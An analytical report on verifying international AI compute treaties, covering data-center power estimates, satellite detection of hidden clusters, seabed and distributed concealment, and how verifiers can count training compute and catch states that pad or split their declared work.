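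The conversion also changes as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that this data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,300 per megawatt, for the third quarter of 2028. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so the figures would be somewhat different under a treaty that uses 16-bit speed.) At these rates, a fixed limit of 10 MW of IT power would allow about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. Drafters would have to lower the limit regularly, or limit the number of chips and use the meter to check whether the declared number is plausible.

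Outsiders can estimate a site's power without a meter by counting cooling units on satellite images. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how a unit's size and number of fans relate to the heat it can remove. One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gives 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors, however. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

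Epoch AI now expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the limit is 10 MW, an estimate of 13 MW would justify a visit but could not establish a violation. Cooling units also indicate how much power a site could use, while the limit applies to actual use. Satellite images can at least show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* infers this for a site in Virginia from the colored traces that moving fans leave in the image.

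### How a data center looks at four sizes

Undeclared sites have no meters, so investigators must look for external signs. The table summarises what they would find at four sizes. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent and their descriptions of the equipment at the three smaller sizes. The entry for 100,000 H100-equivalents is based on Epoch AI's images of sites that large.

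| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Sites with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | several very large cooling towers, or long rows of chillers | smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | an array of cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | factories, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals and universities |
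| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few ordinary air-conditioning condensers | millions of shops and small businesses |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs far more cooling than most buildings its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they produce enough heat to need cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore worth investigating. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling no longer stands out, because many mid-size buildings have the same chillers. At 100, the outdoor units are of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

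Electricity records also become less useful as the data centers get smaller. Data centers draw nearly constant power, while most shops and offices use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten report a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW (70% confidence interval). The true number is probably higher because the estimate misses some corporate and Chinese sites. Investigators could still check every site on a list of this length, although they would have to add other customers with a constant load, such as paper mills, chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW. At that level, any business with large refrigerators or telephone equipment normally has a constant load too.

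Other methods add little to a search. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but the photographs show the same roofs and cooling units as satellite images. The chips in a training run exchange large amounts of data, but this traffic stays inside the site, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Vibration and sound sensors have to be close to the building, so they can only confirm suspicions about a site that has already been identified. They are most useful for underground sites.

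These sizes determine which training ceilings a search can protect. The 32,000 H100s that could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year draw 32 to 48 MW, well within the range that satellites can detect. The 320 that could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP draw less than half a megawatt, and the 32 that could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling draw less than 50 kW. Better hardware will make even the largest of these clusters harder to find. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, the equivalent of 32,000 H100s would need only about 14 MW of IT power.

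A violator could also divide 32,000 chips among ten sites of 3 to 5 MW each and train one model across all of them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods makes such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This is plausible for tens of thousands of chips, since each additional site requires more staff and deliveries, and so involves more people who might talk, but it is much less convincing for 32 chips in a single room.

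### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites can detect data centers above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In his test, the program recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Since the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW without ruling it out below that.

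The reported number of data centers found is not enough to judge a search program, because its value also depends on how many harmless buildings it flags. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which are hidden data centers, and a program finds all ten but also flags one harmless building in a thousand. Investigators would receive about 1,010 addresses, of which about 1,000 would be false alarms.

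False alarms are likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and says they may even confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. It suggests infrared images as an additional test, since a data center stays at nearly the same temperature all day. The company SatVu offers such images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. But blast furnaces and cement kilns, which SatVu also plans to monitor, run around the clock too, so a steady temperature may not be enough to identify a data center.

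Large data centers can also escape notice without anyone hiding them. Sites above 10 MW normally have conspicuous cooling, but Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Investigators would have to notice the backup generators and the electrical substation instead. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat per square metre. Some sites don't use standard buildings, and Meta is putting tens of thousands of chips into tents in Ohio, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

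Epoch AI's catalog gives an idea of how much a public search can find. In November 2025, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is rapid progress for an organisation without spies or inspection powers. But its researchers usually find a building by starting from a company announcement, news report or permit, which they wouldn't have for a secret site.

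Sales records can also be used to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from revenue figures, and assigns them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these. They take the chips that would still be untraced, on the order of a million, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

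This bound is very loose. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, a million H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, but they would draw at least 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and satellites would find them easily. The same chips could instead form over 30,000 separate clusters of 32, which is more worrying. The ownership figures also have gaps that matter to a treaty. They do not show where a company keeps its chips, and the Chinese total leaves out smuggled ones.

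### Deliberate concealment

So far, the evidence concerns data centers that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also say that researchers have barely studied concealment. Some countermeasures are simple, such as using on-site generators, which leave no trace in the utility's records, or putting soft mountings under the machines, which can absorb vibration.

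Teague and colleagues examined one hiding place in detail, the seabed. Their imagined cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents consists of 75 to 100 steel pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, at a depth of about 35 metres. Seawater cools the chips and also carries away the evidence. To see why, consider 200 MW of waste heat entering a current that is 100 metres wide and mixes to a depth of 10 metres. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules. The surface therefore warms by less than 0.3 °C if the current is faster than

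200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second.

Coastal currents are usually faster than this, and natural variation would mask such a small change. Underwater microphones could pick up the transformers' hum from 5 to 20 km away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

Construction and repairs are harder to hide. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and observers can track them by transponder or radar satellite. Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many repairs require a technician to unplug or clean a part by hand, so an underwater cluster would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment.

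Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in and chips can arrive by truck. Such sites may be easier to find once they are running, but their construction attracts much less attention. If a state finishes a site before the treaty takes effect, inspectors will have no construction to observe.

### Whether an image classifier makes this a Level 2 check

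Analysts could not monitor every building in a large country by eye, so a program would have to make the first selection. A search on this scale is feasible. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines around the world using image models trained on labelled examples, with a further model to remove false alarms. Building such a tool takes machine-learning expertise, so the search for data centers would seem to be a Level 2 check.

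The rule against undeclared clusters is still a Level 1 obligation, because the program only produces a list of addresses. An inspector then visits an address, checks whether it contains AI chips, and compares any chips with the register. The evidence is what the inspector finds there, so nobody needs to know why the program flagged the building.

The prover may refuse the visit, which would leave the verifier with only a suspicion. But a refusal can be established without technical skill, and Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat it as a violation in itself or as grounds to presume that the state is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

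The argument is weaker when the program finds nothing. Inspectors don't visit buildings the program doesn't flag, so confidence that a country has no hidden site depends on how many sites the program misses. The verifier can partly estimate this by running the program on images of known data centers, as Clymer did, and counting how many it finds. But a state that obtains the program, or builds a similar one, can alter a roof until the program no longer flags it, and estimating that risk does take Level 2 skill. Human analysts could make the verifier less dependent on the program by examining a random sample of the images it didn't flag. The verifier doesn't need a frontier model at any point.

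### How much doubt to accept

No search can prove that a country has no hidden data center, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would require an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about the remaining risk rather than an expert calculation, and both governments knew that inspections also create opportunities for espionage. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

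A quota on visits to suspicious buildings would raise the same problem. If a search produces 1,010 addresses and ten are undeclared data centers, seven visits chosen at random have about a 7% chance of including at least one of the ten, and three visits have about a 3% chance. Better leads would improve these odds, but governments would have to judge what odds are good enough, since that can't be calculated.

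Opponents of a treaty can take advantage of this. During the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the ones that most favored a cheater. Opponents of an AI treaty could use underwater data centers in the same way. Because such data centers are possible, a senator could demand that a treaty provide a way to detect every one of them. The best answer is an estimate of how hard they are to build and repair, though it will not satisfy someone who wants the treaty to fail.

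Daley's central argument is that attempts to reduce doubt about compliance can make agreement harder. A state that fears espionage gives the verifier less data, which leaves more doubt. Domestic critics on the other side then demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis helps the verifier find violations, but it also helps a rival extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, the verifier needs only the highest electricity reading to check a megawatt limit, but a minute-by-minute record could also show when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its equipment fails. A rival could store that record and analyse it years later with better software.

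Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should keep the compliance result separate from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected and kept. A megawatt limit could probably meet this requirement, because a sealed meter could report once a month whether power draw had exceeded 10 MW, and engineers from both sides could examine its design in advance. A year earlier, Baker and colleagues proposed similar safeguards for more demanding checks. Both sides would vet the sensors, the readings would be analysed confidentially, and oversight would be restricted to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They acknowledge that much of this technology has yet to be built or tested. Daley regards it as conjecture that the separation he requires would hold against a state.

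These replies work less well for the search than for the meter. Engineers can build a meter that reports a single fact, but an inspector who finds a military laboratory in a suspicious building will leave knowing what was there. A lower training ceiling worsens this problem because more buildings are then large enough to hide a violation, so the verifier has to visit more of them.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, a general-purpose technology for which states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a weak objection to verification, since chips and energy are among the easiest things to count. It is stronger as a prediction that states will refuse to cap resources their economies depend on. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in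 restraint, so he considers a more modest agreement in which states would declare and monitor large training runs but remain free to carry them out.

He also recommends that experts from both sides test detection methods together before their governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its work took two decades, and AI would require much shorter cycles. In a small first exercise, each side could set up a few clusters of between 1 and 10 MW in ordinary buildings and let the other side's analysts look for them. This would test detection in the range where Clymer's sample had only two sites.

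## Adding up training compute

Once a verifier knows which chips a state has, it can calculate how much training those chips could have done. At some sites, two rivals could check a limit on training compute with simple arithmetic. At a large data center that also does other work, the arithmetic gives only an upper bound on training compute.

### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass). The training software then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs about twice as many, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*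 (2026). Together that makes six operations per parameter and token:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training, so text used twice counts twice. The formula applies to dense transformers. Most large language models are transformers, and in a dense one every parameter is used on every token. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the operations that compare tokens with each other, which matter more when the texts are very long.

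*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the model, which has 405 billion parameters, processed about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The model formula is easy to apply, but both numbers in it come from the prover, and the verifier can't observe either one from outside the building. A prover who reports half the tokens halves the calculated total. To confirm the numbers, an engineer has to read the training code and examine the data, or the verifier has to repeat part of the run.

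### Counting from the hardware

The other formula starts from the chips:

training compute in FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time in seconds

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that rate the chips achieve on average.

Even the peak rate is easy to get wrong. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an earlier edition, Nvidia (2024), the rates with asterisks assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a technique that skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the figure used throughout this subject is 989 trillion.

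Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At peak they could perform

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilization, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 40% rate is realistic for training, where developers commonly achieve around 50%, but Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

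Small differences in assumptions can change the answer considerably. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10²⁶ operations. With a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, the formula gives only about 38,000. A treaty should therefore list the peak rate of each type of chip, so that both sides start from the same number.

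The list must also cover different number formats. At 8 bits, the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, so it reaches any total in half the time it would at 16 bits. The MIRI draft's controls begin at 16 H100s, which at the 8-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year instead of two, and 10²² FLOP in 3.7 days instead of 7.3. For a safe upper bound, the verifier should use the fastest format in which developers can train.

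China's national statistics already measure computing power by converting all types of processor to their theoretical peak rate in 32-bit arithmetic, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Operators report every quarter, random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities inspect electricity meters. A treaty could build on these procedures, but it would need a different unit. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at only 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate, so a count in 32-bit operations could make AI chips look much weaker than they are.

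### When the capacity bound is enough

The hardware formula gives the capacity bound at 100% utilization. The table compares the capacity of the 10,000 H100s with four possible ceilings on a training run.

| Ceiling | Time to reach it at peak, 16-bit | Time to reach it at peak, 8-bit | Share of the site's 90-day capacity, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 14 hours | 1.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 6 days | 13% |
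| 10²⁶ FLOP | 117 days | 59 days | 130% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 1,300% |

If the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, the site cannot have exceeded it in 90 days, whatever its chips computed. If the ceiling is 10²⁶, the site could have reached it in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. If the ceiling is 10²⁵ or lower, the bound is above it and so cannot establish whether the site complied. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴, for example, the site could have completed a forbidden run in little more than a day or spent all 90 days answering customers' questions.

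So the common claim that nobody needs AI, or AI expertise, to check a training total is true where the capacity bound lies below the limit. Even then, the bound is only valid on four conditions:

- It includes every chip that could have worked on the run, including chips at other sites.
- It uses the fastest number format suitable for training.
- It covers the whole period in which the run could have taken place.
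- The developer did not start from an existing model, whose earlier training the bound would leave out.

The condition about time is harder to meet than it looks, because the bound rises every day the chips stay on. The verifier therefore has to assume a maximum length for a training run. Developers rarely train for years, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Rahman estimates the longest worthwhile run with a formula that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022:

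longest run in years = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the factors by which chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI grow each year. For an unregulated world, Rahman uses factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which make the longest worthwhile run about 4.5 months. For a world under the MIRI draft, he assumes 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which give about two years. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes longer runs worthwhile, so the verifier has to add up operations over a longer period.

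Drafters can word some obligations so that the capacity bound is always enough to check compliance. As Baker and colleagues note, a cap on the computing power a state owns requires no information about how it uses the chips. A treaty could also forbid all other work at a site licensed for one training run. Every operation there would count toward that run, and the operator would have to switch off the chips before the capacity bound reached the licensed total. At 40% utilization, the developer would get less than half of its licensed training, so it would presumably ask for a larger licence.

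Most large data centers do several kinds of work, and their operators would resist a rule limiting each building to one purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that one large training run, several small ones, and serving a finished model can all use the same total compute. The verifier therefore has to attribute compute to particular models, by determining from code, logs and saved models whether two jobs trained the same model, or whether a job described as inference changed the model's parameters. This takes a machine-learning engineer, so attribution is a Level 2 check.

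### Accounting for the hours of a large site

Baker and colleagues propose a way to limit how much work the engineers have to examine. The verifier estimates a site's total compute use from sensors such as power meters and subtracts the declared uses it has confirmed. If too little remains for a forbidden run, the verifier doesn't need to know what the remaining operations were for. They consider compute better suited to this accounting than the other resources AI needs because AI chips are specialised and bulky. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, researchers can work on other things, and electricity and water have many uses.

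The sensors don't measure operations directly. In the simplest version of the method, they only show how many hours each chip was active, and the verifier calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose all 10,000 H100s were active for the full 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares training and inference totaling 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier confirms these declarations. The verifier assumes that an efficient operator would achieve 50% utilization. At that rate, the declared work would take about 16.9 million chip-hours, which leaves about 4.7 million unexplained, enough for a hidden run of about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

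However, there may be no hidden run, since the declared work would also fill all 21.6 million chip-hours if the operator had achieved 39% utilization instead of 50%. But if the verifier assumed 39%, an operator who secretly achieved 50% could declare the same work and use the spare hours for something else. The verifier therefore has to assume a high figure to catch cheating, which will make an honest but less efficient operator look suspicious.

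How much this matters depends on the ceiling. One percentage point of utilization at this site corresponds to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP over 90 days, so an error of 1.3 points is enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while hiding 10²⁵ FLOP takes an error of 13 points. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar workloads or theoretical models, but expect that significant error could remain. Weather also affects throughput, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. On a declared total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that variation is 3 to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the upper figure is more than half of the MIRI draft's ceiling. At a site of this size, the method might work for ceilings of 10²⁵ FLOP and above, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ would require a precision that nobody has demonstrated. Baker and colleagues designed the method for much larger projects.

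A more ambitious version estimates the operations from energy:

total operations = energy used by the chips × operations per unit of energy

If an H100 reached its peak rate at its rated power of 700 watts, it would perform about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The real figure varies with temperature, wear, the type of arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and clock speed. Operations per second rise in proportion to clock speed, but power rises faster, so a chip can perform more operations per joule when it runs slowly. A prover could therefore run its chips slowly and perform more operations than a verifier would estimate from their energy use and the full-speed figure.

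An energy reading is often consistent with more than one amount of computation, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving a model. Baker and colleagues show how a prover could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover claims that the first server did A and the second did B, and shows results for 100 units of each. In fact, the first did B and the second did A, so the prover has another 100 units of each that it never declared. The verifier can defend against this by rejecting any account in which swapping the jobs would have produced more of both.

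Finer measurements reduce the error. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used for cooling and networks. Measuring every chip separately avoids this subtraction, but it may require new parts inside thousands of servers. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, which is a way of classifying workloads and has its own difficulties.

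To reduce false alarms, the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed efficiency. The United States might then have to teach Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently, or vice versa. Baker and colleagues recognise that this would transfer some technology, but only a limited amount, because training at about 50% utilization is already common.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the final argument, that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying chip activity. The figures above suggest that this understates the difficulty if the ceiling is low and the site is large.

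### Recomputed, duplicated and padded work

The verifier also has to decide which operations to count. During training, the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. If memory is short, the software discards some of these results and calculates them again, so the chips perform more operations than the model formula gives. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

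A run with 9 × 10²³ FLOP by the model formula could therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations on the hardware, and would comply with a ceiling of 10²⁴ only by the first count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that a developer should count all the operations it uses on a system, because leaving out recomputation lets it manipulate the total. This also makes sense for a treaty, since meters measure hardware operations. But to match the meter readings with declared work, the verifier has to know how much recomputation to allow. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest rule would forbid recomputation altogether, but that would make training considerably less efficient. Inference has no backward pass, so the two counts are normally the same.

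A prover who wants to hide a run at a declared site also has a reason to exaggerate its lawful work, because every hour it can explain is an hour the verifier won't investigate. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- The prover runs a job once and declares it several times, perhaps with small changes. The verifier can search the declarations for near-duplicates and require them to be rare.
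- It submits code that contains useless calculations, which it never actually ran. The verifier has to find this padding in the code, and can check whether the resulting model is as good as one with that much training should be.
- It declares that a large model produced some outputs, although a cheaper method predicted them. The verifier can ask for the intermediate results inside the large model, which are harder to fake.

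Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of these to counter. They suggest checking the code with a compiler and an AI model that can read code. Human engineers could replace the model by examining a sample of the code, but they would be slower and might miss well-disguised padding. Either way, checking for padding takes more technical skill than adding up chip-hours.

### What belongs in the total

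Even a verifier with perfect measurements needs a rule about which operations count toward a model. Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute used to prepare data. A narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work into the categories it excludes.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with additional training, is the most obvious case. If the compute count restarts with each round, ten laboratories could pass a model along and each add 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's post-training limit, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A treaty can prevent this by requiring that all rounds in a model's history be added together, but the verifier then has to establish which model each round started from, which can't be determined from chip-hours. The limit is also so low that 10,000 H100s at peak would reach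 10²³ FLOP in less than three hours. That is 0.13% of their capacity over 90 days, so sensor-based accounting has little chance of finding such a violation.

**Reinforcement learning** combines inference and training. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two FLOP per parameter. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the post-training limit. Generating the attempts takes another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the whole process exceeds the limit if generation counts toward it.

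Reinforcement learning also makes a single total less informative, though the operations are no harder to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet o1 did much better on difficult science and mathematics questions. According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have gained almost nothing. This supports the MIRI draft's decision to set a lower limit for post-training, although a limit ten times lower may still be too high.

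**Synthetic data** is training text written by another model. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If these operations don't count, a developer can use them to produce better data and still use the full 10²⁴ FLOP for training. Casper and colleagues note that machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. They therefore recommend separate limits on compute and cost, so that a developer cannot avoid one limit by switching its source of data. Costs are also easier to audit when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer knows how much it paid but not how many operations the model used.

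**Distillation** trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student can become very capable with little training of its own. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which its developers trained partly on outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended accounting rules that would allow developers to leave out the teacher's training, while draft guidelines from the European Commission count it.

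If ten student models learn from one teacher model, each student's training total should include all of the teacher's training compute, because each student benefits from it. But the chips trained the teacher only once. A verifier therefore needs one account for models, where the same operation can count toward many totals, and another for sites, where it counts only once toward the chip-hours used. If a treaty used a single account for both, a state could declare the teacher's training ten times and hide other work that took nine times as many chip-hours as that training.

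**Mixture-of-experts models** consist of many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so *N* in the model formula must be the number of parameters active for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using all 600 billion would give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times too much. The hardware formula avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's design.

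Exemptions cause further difficulties. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind publicly downloadable models and data, since records of how others made them are often unreliable. They suggest still counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released recently, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. In a treaty between states, this rule would have to cover releases by anyone in the same country, because one national laboratory could publish the half-trained model for another.

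Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, as long as it doesn't make the model more capable. They accept that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, so they want a written justification that auditors can examine. This is a reasonable compromise for domestic regulation, but in a treaty it would turn a count into a Level 3 dispute about whether a round of training had made a model more capable. Counting all training and setting the limit slightly higher would be simpler.

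### Runs split between sites and providers

A developer can also divide a large run into parts that each stay below the limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the banking term for dividing a transaction into amounts too small to report. In a sequential split, the developer partly trains the model with one cloud provider and continues with another. In a parallel split, the developer trains copies of the model at several sites at the same time and regularly combines the results.

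Their method relies on cloud providers, which already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A provider flags every job that exceeds a threshold for total operations, speed or the bandwidth between machines. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, and they suggest 10²⁴ for a limit of 10²⁶. A central body then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, both those that follow one another and those that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. It orders an inspection if the sum is too large or the combined speed is high enough to finish a forbidden run within three or four years.

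Checking a limit on training compute is mostly addition, but a low ceiling requires very many inspections. A customer needs about 1,070 H100s running at peak speed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, and few customers rent that many. Only 11 H100s are needed for 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, the speed test would flag almost every cluster large enough for the draft to cover.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help the developer, because fake activity can only add to the operations the job needs. They are right about the flagging step, since a disguised training job is still large and the provider will still flag it. But the provider will also flag every large inference service, and the inspectors then have to tell training from inference. A disguise could work at that step, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* is right that the method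 fails there if customers can make training look like other work.

The method also assumes that the customer cheats and the provider is honest. Under a treaty, both may work for the same government, which could invent customers or falsify the records. The verifier would then have to add up the jobs of all customers in the country. In any country with a large AI industry, that total exceeds every proposed ceiling, so the verifier can only look for evidence that particular sites worked together.

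Seferis and Fist expect data traffic to provide this evidence. Sites that train one model in parallel have to exchange updates, which are about as large as the model. When they wrote, new methods had reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but only in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. They thought even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible pattern at the frontier. Developers have since compressed updates for a much larger model. Rahman describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that its developers trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. They compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that the sites training an earlier model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern.

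Rahman simulated how much training compute a violator could accumulate in about two years using sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents each, connected at 100 megabits per second. Two such sites would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware. Exceeding 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and about $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The results for the larger totals are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. The result for 10²⁴ needs hardly any extrapolation, since it involves only two sites and Covenant-72B had already reached half that total.

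Splitting a run across sites wastes compute. In the simulation, 34 sites are only 37% as efficient as a single site, so they must perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match a normal run of 10²⁵. If the treaty counts operations, this inefficiency makes the violation larger. But inspectors must show that the sites are working on the same run, which is hard because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average download speed of an American household, and can vary the timing of its traffic or send it through intermediaries.

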